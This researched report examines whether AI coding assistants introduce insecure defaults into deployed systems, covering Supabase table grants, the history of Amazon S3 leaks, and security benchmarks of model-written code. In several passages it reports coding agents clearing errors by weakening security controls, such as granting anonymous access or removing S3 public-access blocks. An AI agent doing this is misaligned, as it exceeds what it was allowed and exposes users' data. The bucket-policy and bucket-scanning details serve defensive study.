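# Do AI coding assistants introduce insecure defaults into deployed systems?

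## How an insecure default gets from a prompt into a running system

AI coding assistants write software from instructions in ordinary language. Some complete a line while a programmer types. Others, called coding agents, read a project's files, edit them and run commands by themselves until they finish a task. In vibe coding, a person describes an application, an agent builds all of it, and people read little or none of the code.

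An insecure default is a setting or coding choice that leaves a system exposed unless someone notices and changes it. The claim that assistants introduce such defaults may mean that models generate flawed code, that the flaws reach live systems, or that a person doing the work would have avoided them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

A large and growing share of new software is now written with AI coding assistants. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, developers propose changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers accept or reject. According to GitHub's yearly *Octoverse* report (2026), more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that this figure counts pull requests, not lines of code,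 and is a minimum because GitHub includes only the agents it can detect. Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

### Defaults, misconfigurations and access rules

A default is the value a system uses when nobody picks one. A phone that locks itself after a minute has a secure default, while a home router that ships with the password "admin" has an insecure one. The router's owner may never find out, because the router still works.

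A misconfiguration is a security flaw in how someone set up a service, rather than in the program's logic. Suppose a company keeps scanned contracts in a bucket, a named container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. If the company leaves the bucket open to the public, that is a misconfiguration, even if the program that uploads the contracts has no bugs.

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization, or access control, determines what that user may read or change. Suppose a web shop checks Ben's password and shows him invoice 1041. If the shop doesn't also check which invoices he is authorized to see, he can change the number in the address bar to 1042 and see a stranger's invoice.

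Access rules can be defined in settings or in the program itself. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 live applications built almost entirely by AI agents and found 339 access-control flaws: 261 in server code, 77 in browser code, and one in a configuration file.

### From a prompt to an open table

In an invented example, Nadia runs a bicycle repair shop and types "build me a customer list" into an AI application builder. It creates a web page with a search box and a form, backed by a database table of names, phone numbers and addresses.

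Nadia's prompt doesn't say who may see the list, though it is obvious to her that only her staff should. Deng and colleagues call such a requirement a hidden security rule. Safe code needs it, but the request leaves it out and the application runs fine without it. They traced 658 of the 1,186 flaws in their audit (55.5%) to such rules. The earliest place to catch the problem is therefore the model, which could add the restriction unprompted or ask Nadia who should have access.

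The generated code creates the table with one short statement, such as `create table public.customers (name text, phone text, address text)`. The web page then fetches rows through an API, an address where programs can request data. The agent may well have added a login screen too. That hides the page from strangers, but it doesn't protect the table if the API accepts requests from people who never logged in.

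Whether it answers them depends on the database rules and the hosting platform's defaults. *Securing your API*, from the database hosting company Supabase, describes two layers of control. Grants decide whether a class of user can reach a table, and row-level security decides which rows they can read or change. For years, new Supabase projects on default settings gave even visitors who had not logged in permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the main "public" area. Unless someone also switched on row-level security, the one-line statement above exposed Nadia's customer records to anyone on the internet.

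Supabase (2026) changed this default in stages. On 30 May 2026 it began rolling out a setting that keeps new tables in new projects unreachable until someone grants access, and it scheduled the same change for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their old grants. The company said it did this because a human used to review each database change and turn on row-level security, whereas agents and scripts now create tables without anyone reading the change.

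Under the new setting, a forgotten grant breaks the application, so Nadia will notice it. The error message contains the command that would fix it, so an agent can correct the mistake itself. But if the agent grants access to anonymous visitors and skips row-level security, it opens the table again. Deng and colleagues attributed 100 flaws to the general pattern of clearing a visible error by weakening a security control.

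The application next needs cloud storage for photographs and backups. The agent can set this up through infrastructure as code, which means text files, such as Terraform templates, from which a cloud provider automatically creates servers, storage and permissions. A public storage bucket then appears as a line that a reviewer or a scanner can read. If Nadia sets up the storage on the provider's website instead, there may be no such line. Sometimes safety depends on a step that the user has never heard of. In one application from the audit, the agent's code exported the database into backup files and relied on the user to keep them out of the shared code. The user published the files, which contained email addresses and scrambled passwords, on GitHub.

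Then Nadia presses "publish", logs in and sees her customers. Her test cannot reveal the fault, because an open table looks the same as a closed one to someone with permission to read it. A scanner could still flag the table, and Supabase runs its own, the Security Advisor. Nadia has no reviewer. In a company, a second developer would normally read the change before release, although reviewers are under strain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The increase in revisions could mean that reviewers are catching more of the faults or that the code contains more of them.

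Many applications are never published. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 vibe-coded projects from GitHub and found a working public address for 1,007 of them, about 11%. A flaw in one of the others is still a flaw in generated code, but as far as anyone can tell from outside, it exposes no one.

### Four sources of a bad default

The open table could have come about in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

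Some insecure defaults come from the agent itself, which picks an unsafe design nobody asked for, often because it is the quickest way to produce something that runs. Deng and colleagues counted 174 flaws that began as design shortcuts suitable for a demonstration. One application stored users' login tokens in the browser using an "encryption" function that only re-encoded the text in a form anyone can reverse.

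An insecure default can also come from the user's instructions. In one project, the agent followed directions in its instruction file to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a place or two, and then store the key in the shared code. Deng and colleagues found only nine flaws of this type, but they could count only those where the instruction survived in the project's files or comments. Most prompts leave no such trace, so the true number is probably higher.

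Insecure code already in a project can also act as a template. Sun and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed a stretch of code where a known memory error had once occurred and asked an agent to fill the gap. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe. Across five models, the share of answers that were both working and secure was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the unsafe version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

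Nadia's case is closer to their other experiment, in which agents wrote 96 small web applications next to unrelated finished ones. The effect there was much weaker: the agents did 3.4 points worse on average with insecure neighbours than with none. The agents often had the knowledge to do better. Asked afterwards to review their faulty C and C++ code, three of them identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the problem in its original closing message for 11.8% of faulty answers, and the other two never had.

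The last source is the hosting platform's setting, as with the old Supabase grants. Unlike the other sources, this setting affects both hand-written and generated software.

A flaw can have more than one of these sources. Nadia's table leaked because the platform's old grants allowed access to it and the model did not restrict that access. A researcher who records only one cause per flaw will probably blame the code, because that is what they have available to examine. Percentages by cause are therefore less precise than they appear.

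### Scanners, exploit tests and audits

Researchers find flaws in three main ways. They usually label what they find with a number from the CWE, a standard catalogue of weakness types in which incorrect authorization is CWE-863. (A CVE number, by contrast, identifies one reported vulnerability in one particular product.)

A static scanner checks code or configuration against a list of risky patterns without running anything. The largest studies rely on static scanning because it is fast, inexpensive to run and produces the same result every time. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, note that static analysis cannot account for context or behaviour at run time. Scanners therefore raise false alarms and miss real flaws. A scanner will flag a public bucket whether it holds contracts or the company logo. It can report that a table has no row-level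 security, but if a rule lets every logged-in user read every row, it cannot determine whether the owner intended that.

An exploit test attacks the running program and records a flaw only if the attack works. For Nadia's application, a tester would add a fake customer, request the table without logging in, and look for the fake name in the reply. Finding the name would be solid proof of a flaw, but a failed attack proves little because the test covers only the attacks that someone thought to write. One flaw can also keep a test from detecting another. One of Sun and colleagues' test applications had both badly protected credentials and a missing authorization rule, but the check for the credentials flaw didn't report it because the missing rule had already exposed the same data.

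Human auditors can take the purpose of the software into account and see, for example, that a list of home addresses ought to be private. But human audits are slow, and Egli and Balebako cite research in which their effectiveness varied widely. Deng and colleagues combined automated and human review. They ran two AI agents, each with two sets of auditing instructions, over the 200 applications and got 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that the AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. An automated check of whether each one was exploitable cut these to 1,287, and two human experts confirmed 1,186. About 44% of the merged candidates were therefore rejected, and a study that relied on the raw output would have greatly overstated the problem.

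To check whether they had missed anything, they also had two outside researchers review 20 of the projects without seeing the reports. The researchers found nothing new, but with only 20 projects checked, the true miss rate could still be as high as roughly 15%.

### The same code, several rates

Published "vulnerability rates" differ in large part because they use different denominators. Suppose an assistant builds ten applications, each with 20 prompts, 5,000 lines of code and 15 cloud resources (such as servers, buckets and databases). A perfect auditor finds 30 flaws, six of them in cloud settings. The flaws appear in 24 of the 200 answers and in eight of the ten applications.

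| Counted per | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample (one answer to one prompt) | 24 of 200 answers have a flaw | 12% |
| 1,000 lines of code | 30 flaws in 50,000 lines | 0.6 |
| 100 cloud resources | 6 flaws in 150 resources | 4 |
| Application | 8 of 10 have a flaw | 80% |

A headline could truthfully use 12%, the share of answers with a flaw, or 80%, the share of applications with at least one. The figures differ mostly because each application combines many answers. If each answer had an independent 12% chance of a flaw, an application built from 20 answers would have a 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%, chance of containing at least one. The invented 80% figure is lower because these flaws cluster in some applications.

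Vulnerability density, the number of flaws per unit of output, also falls when an assistant writes more code without removing any flaws. An assistant that used twice as many lines for the same ten applications, with the same 30 flaws, would halve its rate to 0.3. Density can also rank real applications in the opposite order from flaws per application. In Deng and colleagues' audit, applications of up to 5,000 lines had 2.13 flaws each, or 0.85 per 1,000 lines, while those above 20,000 lines had 12.38 each, or 0.22 per 1,000 lines. Across the whole sample, there were 5.93 flaws per application and 0.41 per 1,000 lines, and 91% of applications had at least one flaw.

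### Compared with what?

None of those rates measures what the assistant added. That is the number of flaws in people's deployed systems when they use the tool, minus the number the same people would have had without it.

For a professional developer the second number is well above zero. Without an assistant she would have written the customer list by hand, perhaps on the same platform with the same open grants, and might have forgotten the same rule. Nadia cannot program. Without the tool she would have kept her notebook, nothing would have gone online, and the second number is zero. Every flaw in her application is then an addition, even if its code is better than the professional's. (Had she paid for a ready-made customer database instead, the fair comparison would be with the flaws in that product.)

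The two cases can change the total number of flaws in opposite directions. Suppose that people working without assistants would put 100 applications online with four flaws each, and that with assistants they would put 300 online with two flaws each. Assistants would then halve the number of flaws per application but raise the total from 400 to 600.

Most research that compares humans with models tests only which of them writes safer code for the same task, and even that is hard to do fairly. Egli and Balebako argue that both sides need the same exercise, instructions and computing environment, that the human's experience should match the level of the model, and that only working code should be scored for security. Earlier comparisons often fell short of this. In one, by Cotroneo and colleagues, the models worked from a function's description and first line, which the researchers had extracted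 from finished human code, so the two sides arguably started from different tasks. In another, by Licorish and colleagues, both sides got the same prompt for each of 72 tasks, but one person wrote all of the human answers. Egli and Balebako found that such studies have reached conflicting results about which side writes more secure code. Even a perfectly matched study would not cover Nadia's case, because she has no hand-written version to compare with the model's code.

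## Misconfigured cloud storage before AI assistants, and what changing the defaults did

People were leaking private files through cloud storage long before AI assistants wrote any settings, and that record is the baseline for judging AI-written configuration. Most of the evidence concerns Amazon S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Outsiders can test whether an S3 bucket is open, and AWS has changed the service's defaults twice. The effects of those changes should show how much defaults matter.

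### How S3 answers a stranger

Suppose Nadia keeps her shop's photographs and database backups in an S3 bucket called `nadia-backups`. Its web address includes that name, and anyone can send a request to it. Software belonging to an AWS customer signs its requests, so S3 can identify the account. A stranger's browser sends unsigned requests, which S3 treats as coming from an anonymous user, according to AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3*.

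S3 next gathers every rule that applies to the request and checks them in the order given in AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request*. It first checks whether the sender's own AWS account permits the action, but skips this step if the sender has no account. It then checks the bucket owner's rules and rejects the request if any of them explicitly denies access. Finally, it checks the rules of the file's owner, who is usually also the bucket owner. If no rule grants access, S3 returns an "Access Denied" error. The stranger gets this error from a new bucket because it contains no grant to outsiders.

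Nadia can add a grant in two ways. The older one is an access control list (ACL), a short list of who may do what with a bucket or a single file. AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* describes two ready-made groups that she could add to it. "All Users" means everyone on the internet. "Authenticated Users" means anyone with an AWS account, though the name suggests only her own staff. Permission to read a bucket lets people list the names of its files, while permission to read a file lets them open it.

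The other way is a bucket policy, a text document with rules for the whole bucket. This rule would open Nadia's:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::nadia-backups/*"
}
```

The first asterisk stands for anyone and the second for every file. Nadia may only have wanted her logo to appear on her website, but the rule also publishes the customer backups stored next to the logo and every backup she adds later.

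Block Public Access overrides both kinds of grant with four switches, two for ACLs and two for policies. In each pair, one switch makes S3 reject new public grants and the other cancels the effect of existing ones. Nadia can set them for one bucket or for her whole account, and S3 applies whichever setting is stricter. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to something fixed, such as a particular account or a narrow range of internet addresses, so a policy that admits half of all internet addresses still counts as public.

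| Nadia's settings | Can a stranger list the files? | Can a stranger download a backup? |
|---|---|---|
| New bucket, no grants | No | No |
| Bucket ACL lets All Users read | Yes | No, unless the file has its own grant |
| The policy above | No | Yes, with the file's name |
| Both grants | Yes | Yes |
| Both grants, all four switches on | No | No |

The override leaves the grants in place. If Nadia turns the override off a year later to fix a broken web page, the forgotten policy takes effect again.

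### Three ways a wrong grant did harm

In June 2017 a researcher at the security firm UpGuard found a storage bucket named "verizon-sftp" whose contents anyone could download. It belonged to NICE Systems, which handled call-centre technology for the US phone carrier Verizon. UpGuard reported in *Cloud Leak* (2017) that the bucket held daily logs of customer-service calls from January to June, with names, addresses, phone numbers and account details. NICE had masked the account PINs in most of the logs, but one file alone contained 6,000 readable PINs. A caller with a PIN could pose as the customer and take over the account.

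UpGuard estimated that the leak affected as many as 14 million customers, extrapolating from the number of accounts per day in the sample it had downloaded. Verizon put the number at 6 million. Fortune (2017) relayed the explanation that someone had misconfigured a security setting through "human error", along with Verizon's statement that nobody had stolen the data. UpGuard found the bucket on 8 June and told Verizon on 13 June, but the bucket stayed open to the public until 22 June. It may have been open for months before that.

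A bucket that strangers can write to also lets them tamper with any website that uses its files. In February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* website was serving readers hidden code that mined cryptocurrency. Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, trace the infection to a bucket that held parts of the site and let anonymous visitors upload and overwrite files.

Most leaks get no press coverage, and owners can be slow to close them. In December 2019, Cable and colleagues (*Stratosphere*, 2021) reported ten open buckets that appeared to hold sensitive files. A software conference had exposed thousands of travel documents from financial aid recipients. It replied the same day, closed the bucket and searched its systems for similar mistakes. A travel agency had exposed more than 8,000 documents, including passports. The researchers could not identify that bucket's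 owner, so they asked AWS to pass on the warning, and the agency closed it. A property management company said it knew about the problem but left its bucket open. A bucket with over 20,000 personal documents from users of a messaging app became private more than a year after the report. When the researchers wrote up the results, five of the ten buckets were still exposed.

### Counting open buckets from outside

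AWS publishes no list of buckets, so researchers have to find them by guessing names or looking for traces. In the first half of 2018, Continella and colleagues generated 8.6 million candidate names from short letter combinations and altered dictionary words, collected links from the home pages of the million most visited websites, and searched records of past domain-name lookups. They found 240,461 real buckets.

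They requested a list of the files in each bucket. If they got one, they chose up to 30 files at random and requested only each file's technical header, which shows whether the file can be downloaded but doesn't include its contents. The only way to test whether a bucket accepts uploads is to upload something, so they tried to upload a text file explaining the problem to the owner.

In the paper's results, 14.2% of the buckets listed their files to anyone, 11.4% had files that anyone could read, and 2.7% accepted uploads. The introduction gives lower shares of 11.0%, 8.5% and 2.3%. The paper also found 191 websites that loaded images, code or other files that an attacker could have replaced.

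Many open buckets exist to serve pictures to websites, so an open bucket is not necessarily a leak. Of the 27,492 readable buckets, 249 contained database dumps, which are full copies of a database, and 84 contained the most common type of key file, each under 1% of the total. But the researchers checked only file extensions, so a spreadsheet of patients would not have counted.

Cable and colleagues suspected that guessing short names made cloud storage look more secure than it was. When they rebuilt the earlier guessing method, over 99% of the buckets it found had names of three or four characters, whereas 98% of the buckets in lookup records and search results had longer names. So they borrowed methods from password cracking. Their software learned from known bucket names how people combine words such as "prod", "test" and "static" with numbers and random letters, then guessed new names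 in the same style.

With these guesses and other sources, they assembled a list of 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba. About 173,000 of them, or 8%, listed their files publicly (the paper prints 13%, which does not match its own totals). Of the public buckets, 10.6% held files with sensitive-looking names, about five times the share in the earlier study. These files included 683,000 database dumps. Much of the difference between the studies must come from which buckets each team could find, and some from the later study's longer list of file patterns.

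They also found that AWS buckets from the past year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as those from ten years earlier, and 1.6 times as likely as those from five years earlier. "Vulnerable" means that strangers could add files, delete them or change the permissions. The vulnerable share of AWS buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, when AWS launched a tool for detecting exposed sensitive data and published security advice, but was climbing again by 2020. At Google, the share stayed fairly level. The researchers suggest that AWS's permissions had grown more complicated and that cloud storage was attracting less experienced users.

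This is weaker evidence of growing carelessness than it looks. The researchers could check permissions only where the ACL itself was public, which was less than a quarter of the public AWS buckets. Giving everyone full control also makes the ACL public, so the sample probably contains too many of the worst cases. Survivorship also skews the comparison, because an owner who made a dangerous mistake in 2010 had ten years to notice it and close or delete the bucket before the scan, while one who made it in 2020 had a few months. The finding does show that experience and publicity had not solved the problem by 2020.

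Many owners miss even a direct warning. Cable and colleagues found 7,475 warning messages that earlier scanners had left in 4,769 writable buckets. In 46% of cases the owner kept uploading files alongside the message, in one case for eight years. Buckets with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as other recent public buckets to be closed or deleted a month later. Buckets with older warnings were less likely than others to be closed, presumably because attentive owners had already acted.

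### What attackers look for

Attackers also need a bucket's exact name. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), by a team from two University of California campuses, examines how they get it. One team member described the experiment in detail for APNIC (2024), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The team set up more than 100 public decoy buckets. Some had random names, and the team leaked links to them online. Others had guessable names, such as those of well-known companies, and no links.

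Visitors found the decoys by guessing names and were most interested in those named after companies. Requests came from 6,567 internet addresses, and visitors at over 700 of these tried to download a file. They downloaded a fake client list with invented home addresses and social security numbers 160 times, more than any other file. Others uploaded 206 files, among which only two distinct files contained a warning to the owner.

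For a second round, the team named buckets after Fortune 500 companies and planted a document with login details for a decoy server. The team described the server in it as an outside contractor's, so that nobody could reasonably think the bucket's owner had authorised a login. Over six months, visitors from 182 IP addresses downloaded the document, and eight separate actors tried the login details more than 3,000 times in total. Three of them tried all 1,000 possible endings of an incomplete password. Another, whose addresses were traced to a security-testing company, found a bank's bucket, downloaded the document and tried the login within three minutes.

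Real buckets contain such credentials too, though rarely. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, started from GrayhatWarfare, a search engine that listed 453,296 open buckets at four providers in January 2024. They downloaded nine million scripts and settings files and searched them for text that looked like a password or access key. They then tested each candidate with the service it belonged to, using only requests that check whether a key works without touching any data.

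The researchers found 215 working secrets in 192 files, or 0.0036% of the distinct files they checked. This is a minimum, because they left out every type of key that they could not test harmlessly. The leaks were serious for the owners despite the low rate, because 100 of the secrets were AWS access keys, which can open far more than one bucket. The researchers reported 160 of the leaks to the owners they could identify, and 95 were fixed. Some of the other owners closed the bucket but left the key working, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

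### From an optional block to a default

AWS has made new S3 buckets private by default since the service began, so the leaks described above happened because someone granted wider access.

People had good reasons to add grants, because a website needs some public files, but S3 made it hard to choose the right grant. Cable and colleagues count over 100 separate permissions at AWS, 14 at Google and three possible settings at Alibaba. They found 636 buckets, all at AWS, that were private in name but let any stranger change their permissions. These made up 5% of the private AWS buckets whose permissions they could read.

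AWS first tried warnings. In July 2017 it emailed the owners of public buckets, and it later labeled such buckets "Public" on its website and made an automated permission check free. In late 2018, AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* introduced four switches that override public permissions. From then on, the switches were on by default for new buckets that customers created by hand on the AWS website, but off for existing buckets and for those created through commands, programs or infrastructure as code.

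AWS closed the second gap in April 2023. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, the switches are now on and ACLs are off for every new bucket, however the customer creates it. The change reached all regions between 5 and 28 April (AWS, 2023). It did not affect existing buckets.

The 2023 change matters more than the 2018 one for coding agents because agents create storage through commands and templates. If an agent now writes the policy from Nadia's example for a new bucket, AWS rejects it with an error. To publish the files, the agent must first remove the block with a separate command. An agent trying to clear the error may do that, as agents did with other security controls in Deng and colleagues' audit. A block on the whole account would prevent this, provided the agent lacks permission to change account settings.

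### Did the new defaults work?

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from Datadog, which monitors cloud systems for thousands of organisations. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 1.48% of its customers' S3 buckets were public in September 2024, compared with 1.5% a year earlier. The share of buckets covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79% over the same year.

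Both figures date from after April 2023, so they cannot show a drop caused by the switch. They don't show much of a continuing effect either. If coverage rose only because new buckets came with the block, the total number of buckets would have had to grow by about 29%. If none of those new buckets were public, the public share would have fallen to about 1.2%, but it hardly moved. Owners may have removed the block from some new buckets to host websites, or companies may have switched it on for old buckets that were already private. Datadog's mix of customers may also have changed. The figures cannot separate these explanations or show how many buckets are public by mistake rather than on purpose. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives no share for public S3 buckets.

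Changing the default seems to have worked better on Microsoft's Azure. In November 2023 Microsoft began blocking public access by default in new storage accounts, and the share of Datadog customers' Azure storage containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% within about a year. Datadog credits the new default. But the default applied only to new accounts, so the number of containers would have had to almost double in that time for the default alone to halve the share. Probably some owners also closed old containers, or the sample changed.

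Such a drop can mislead, because counts can also fall without a change in defaults. GrayhatWarfare listed 100,702 open Azure containers in July 2023 but only 49,883 in September, before Microsoft changed its defaults. El Yadmani and colleagues saw no pattern in these swings and attributed them to owners closing buckets, new ones appearing, and GrayhatWarfare removing entries on request.

Over longer periods, changes in the lists mostly reflect how thoroughly people search. Shortly after AWS introduced its block, Rapid7's *Securing Buckets with Amazon S3 Block Public Access* counted over 49,000 exposed buckets in two public search tools. GrayhatWarfare alone listed about 37,000 AWS buckets in 2021 and 316,000 in January 2024. El Yadmani and colleagues attribute the later growth, which happened while AWS was tightening its defaults, to better indexing. News of leaks also depends on how much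 people search. UpGuard had a team whose job was to search for open storage, and according to AWSInsider's *Another Wide-Open Amazon S3 Bucket Exposes Verizon Customer Account Data* (2017), it had found the personal details of millions of US voters in another open bucket before it found Verizon's.

The choice of sample also explains why estimates of the human error rate lie so far apart:

| Measurement | Which buckets | Share public |
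|---|---|---|
| Continella and colleagues, 2018 | S3 buckets that outsiders could find, mostly with short or simple names | 14.2% |
| Cable and colleagues, 2021 | Buckets at three providers that outsiders could find, including longer names | about 8% |
| Datadog, 2024 | All S3 buckets of its customers | 1.48% |

Outsiders tend to find buckets connected to the public internet, which are more often public than a company's internal archives. Datadog sees the archives too, but only for organisations that pay for monitoring. A study of AI-written storage settings could therefore make the AI look better or worse than people, depending on which of these figures it used as the human baseline.

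None of these figures is a rate of leaks. The security company Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*. That is close to the 10.6% that Cable and colleagues got from file names. If that share also held for Datadog's customers, between one and two in a thousand of their S3 buckets would be public and contain sensitive data.

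A better test of a default is to compare resources created before and after it changed, as Datadog has done for virtual servers at AWS. These servers get their access credentials from an internal service, which has a newer version that is much harder for attackers to abuse. From late 2022 AWS made the newer version compulsory by default in some of its standard server images, and in 2024 it let customers set the same default for a whole region. In September 2024 the newer version was compulsory on 42% of servers less than two weeks old, but on only 10% of those more than a year old. Growing awareness may account for part of the gap. But many owners had not made the newer version compulsory even though they could have done so without disruption. In the previous two weeks 70% of all servers had used only the newer version, yet just 32% enforced it.

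People also keep insecure defaults. Microsoft's Azure Foundry, a service for running AI models, comes with access keys that never expire. Datadog reported in 2026 that 97% of Azure organisations had kept this default. Of the organisations that use Amazon's equivalent service, 17% have such keys. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts organisations where the keys are available and the second counts those where they are in use.

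Supabase's change in 2026 is the closest case for a database, and there is reason to expect it to help more than the S3 block, because a new default works best against omissions. Supabase's old grants exposed users who left the defaults alone, and those users are now safe. On S3 such users were already safe, and the block is meant to stop people from opening a bucket by mistake.

Both companies left older settings as they were. AWS's *ACCT.08* notes that an S3 bucket created before 28 April 2023 may still lack the block, in which case a single mistaken policy can make it public. An agent that takes over an old project may be working with such a bucket, and will get no error if it makes the files public.

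## Benchmarks of application code written by models and agents

The record on cloud storage covers settings that people chose. Most evidence on AI-written application code comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of programming tasks that researchers give to many models and score in the same way. Benchmarks measure flaws in the generated code, but they cannot show how many flaws reach live systems because nobody deploys the programs.

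In the best-known early test, from 2022, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as a programmer typed, 89 scenarios built around 18 types of weakness. About 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable, as Blain and Noiseux (2026) recount in *Broken by Default*. Researchers still quote that figure, but it comes from a GPT-3-generation model tested on scenarios where mistakes were likely. The test also matched code against known risky patterns, so it did not establish whether the code worked or whether the flaws could be exploited.

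### Attacking a finished backend

Later benchmarks run the code and attack it. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) specifies 28 backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server to answer requests and store data. Models must build each one in 14 frameworks (toolkits such as Django or Express), for a total of 392 tasks in six programming languages.

Each specification lists the backend's endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) and the correct replies. The test software starts the finished program in an isolated container and sends it valid and invalid requests. The program counts as correct if every reply is right.

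The benchmark then runs exploits against each program. One of the 28 backends is a calculator, which might evaluate a visitor's text as code. It would answer "2+2" correctly, but a visitor could also send a command, and the server would run it. Other exploits inspect what the program leaves behind, such as readable passwords in its database. Security experts wrote the exploits from the specifications, so the same attack can be run against all 14 versions of a backend.

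Vero and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 wrote working backends most often, in 60% of tasks. When the backends also had to resist every exploit, o3-mini had the highest success rate, at 35%. About half of the working backends were exploitable.

Fixed benchmarks become less useful over time, because their tasks may end up in models' training data and become too easy for stronger models. Writing a new BaxBench scenario by hand takes about three hours, so *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do most of the work. GPT-5 invents a backend, writes the functional tests and looks for possible attacks. It then prepares two versions of a program, one with the security flaw and one without, and keeps only exploits that succeed on the flawed version and fail on the other. A person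 then spends about 15 minutes checking the scenario.

On the 28 original backends, the generated exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as the experts' exploits did, often because they tried more variants of an attack. The team audited all 71 by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the extra findings are probably real vulnerabilities, and the original BaxBench probably understated how many programs were insecure. However, among 2,227 working programs, the generated exploits missed 164 that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly because they didn't check for readable passwords.

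The resulting benchmark, AutoBaxBench, has 40 new backends. The best model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote working code in 83% of tasks, but only 36% of its programs both worked and resisted the exploits, so more than half of its working programs were exploitable. For Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 28% of programs did both. On the ten largest backends, which have about five endpoints each, Claude 4.5 Sonnet still wrote working code 83% of the time, but only 25% of its programs both worked and resisted the exploits.

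In these tests a model writes the whole program without running it. Agents can run their code and correct it, but when von Arx and colleagues tested models in agent harnesses on the original backends, scores rose only slightly. Sun and colleagues have since run newer models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3) as agents on 24 of the 40 new backends, in the experiment on copied flaws described below.

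### Repeating a task that a human got wrong

Most professional programming changes existing programs. To test agents on this kind of work, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from the history of open-source Python projects. They found cases where a project had fixed a vulnerability and added a test for it. For each case, they restored the version before the fix, deleted the whole feature that contained the vulnerability, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that doesn't mention the vulnerability. The project's ordinary tests check whether the new feature works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it has the same vulnerability.

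SusVibes has 186 such tasks, covering 79 types of weakness, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. The open-source harness SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working features most often, in 57% of tasks. Its features both worked and were secure in only 11.8% of tasks, even though the instructions included a general reminder to consider security.

One of the insecure features was a password check in Django. Some accounts have no usable password, and a safe check takes as long to reject a login attempt on those accounts as on any other. The agent's version rejected these attempts immediately. It passed the functional tests, but an attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the replies.

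Every task in SusVibes is one where a human programmer's code had the flaw being tested, so the human code scores zero on the security tests by construction. About a fifth of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions passed those tests. This doesn't show that the model is safer than people, because the benchmark leaves out all the features that people wrote securely the first time. The 11.8% score isn't evidence that agents are worse than people, either.

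Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, made the comparison with the human more exact. A flaw may be years old by the time it is repaired, so they looked for the change that introduced it, running an input known to trigger the flaw on earlier versions of the project. An agent gets the project as it stood at that moment, along with a description of the same change. The 105 tasks all involve memory errors in C and C++, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data.

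SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best. Its code worked in 46.7% of tasks, and it both worked and was secure in 23.8% of all tasks. So in at least half of its working solutions, the agent avoided the mistake the human had made in the same place.

Chen and colleagues also ran a static scanner, Semgrep, to find new flaws that the human had not introduced. They checked 120 flagged programs by hand and judged about half of the alerts to be false alarms. Another 11.4% were definite vulnerabilities, and the rest could become dangerous under particular conditions. Nearly half of the suspicious cases disappeared when they compared the agent's code with the human's finished version instead of with the project before the change, because the human's code had set off the scanner too.

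### Are newer models safer?

The best-known evidence that models are not getting better at writing secure code comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test that has not changed since 2025. A model completes a single function from a comment describing what the function should do, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. The 80 tasks are split evenly among four programming languages and four types of weakness, and the company has tested more than 150 models. On average, 55% of answers passed, about the same as two years earlier. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average of 56%.

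The averages conceal large differences between the types of weakness:

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Passed, spring update | Passed, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Slip commands into a database query | 82% | 83% |
| Weak cryptography | Break outdated encryption | 86% | 87% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in the program's log | 13% | 12% |

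(The four rates in each column average about 49%, although each type has the same number of tasks. The headline averages and the breakdowns therefore probably cover different sets of models.)

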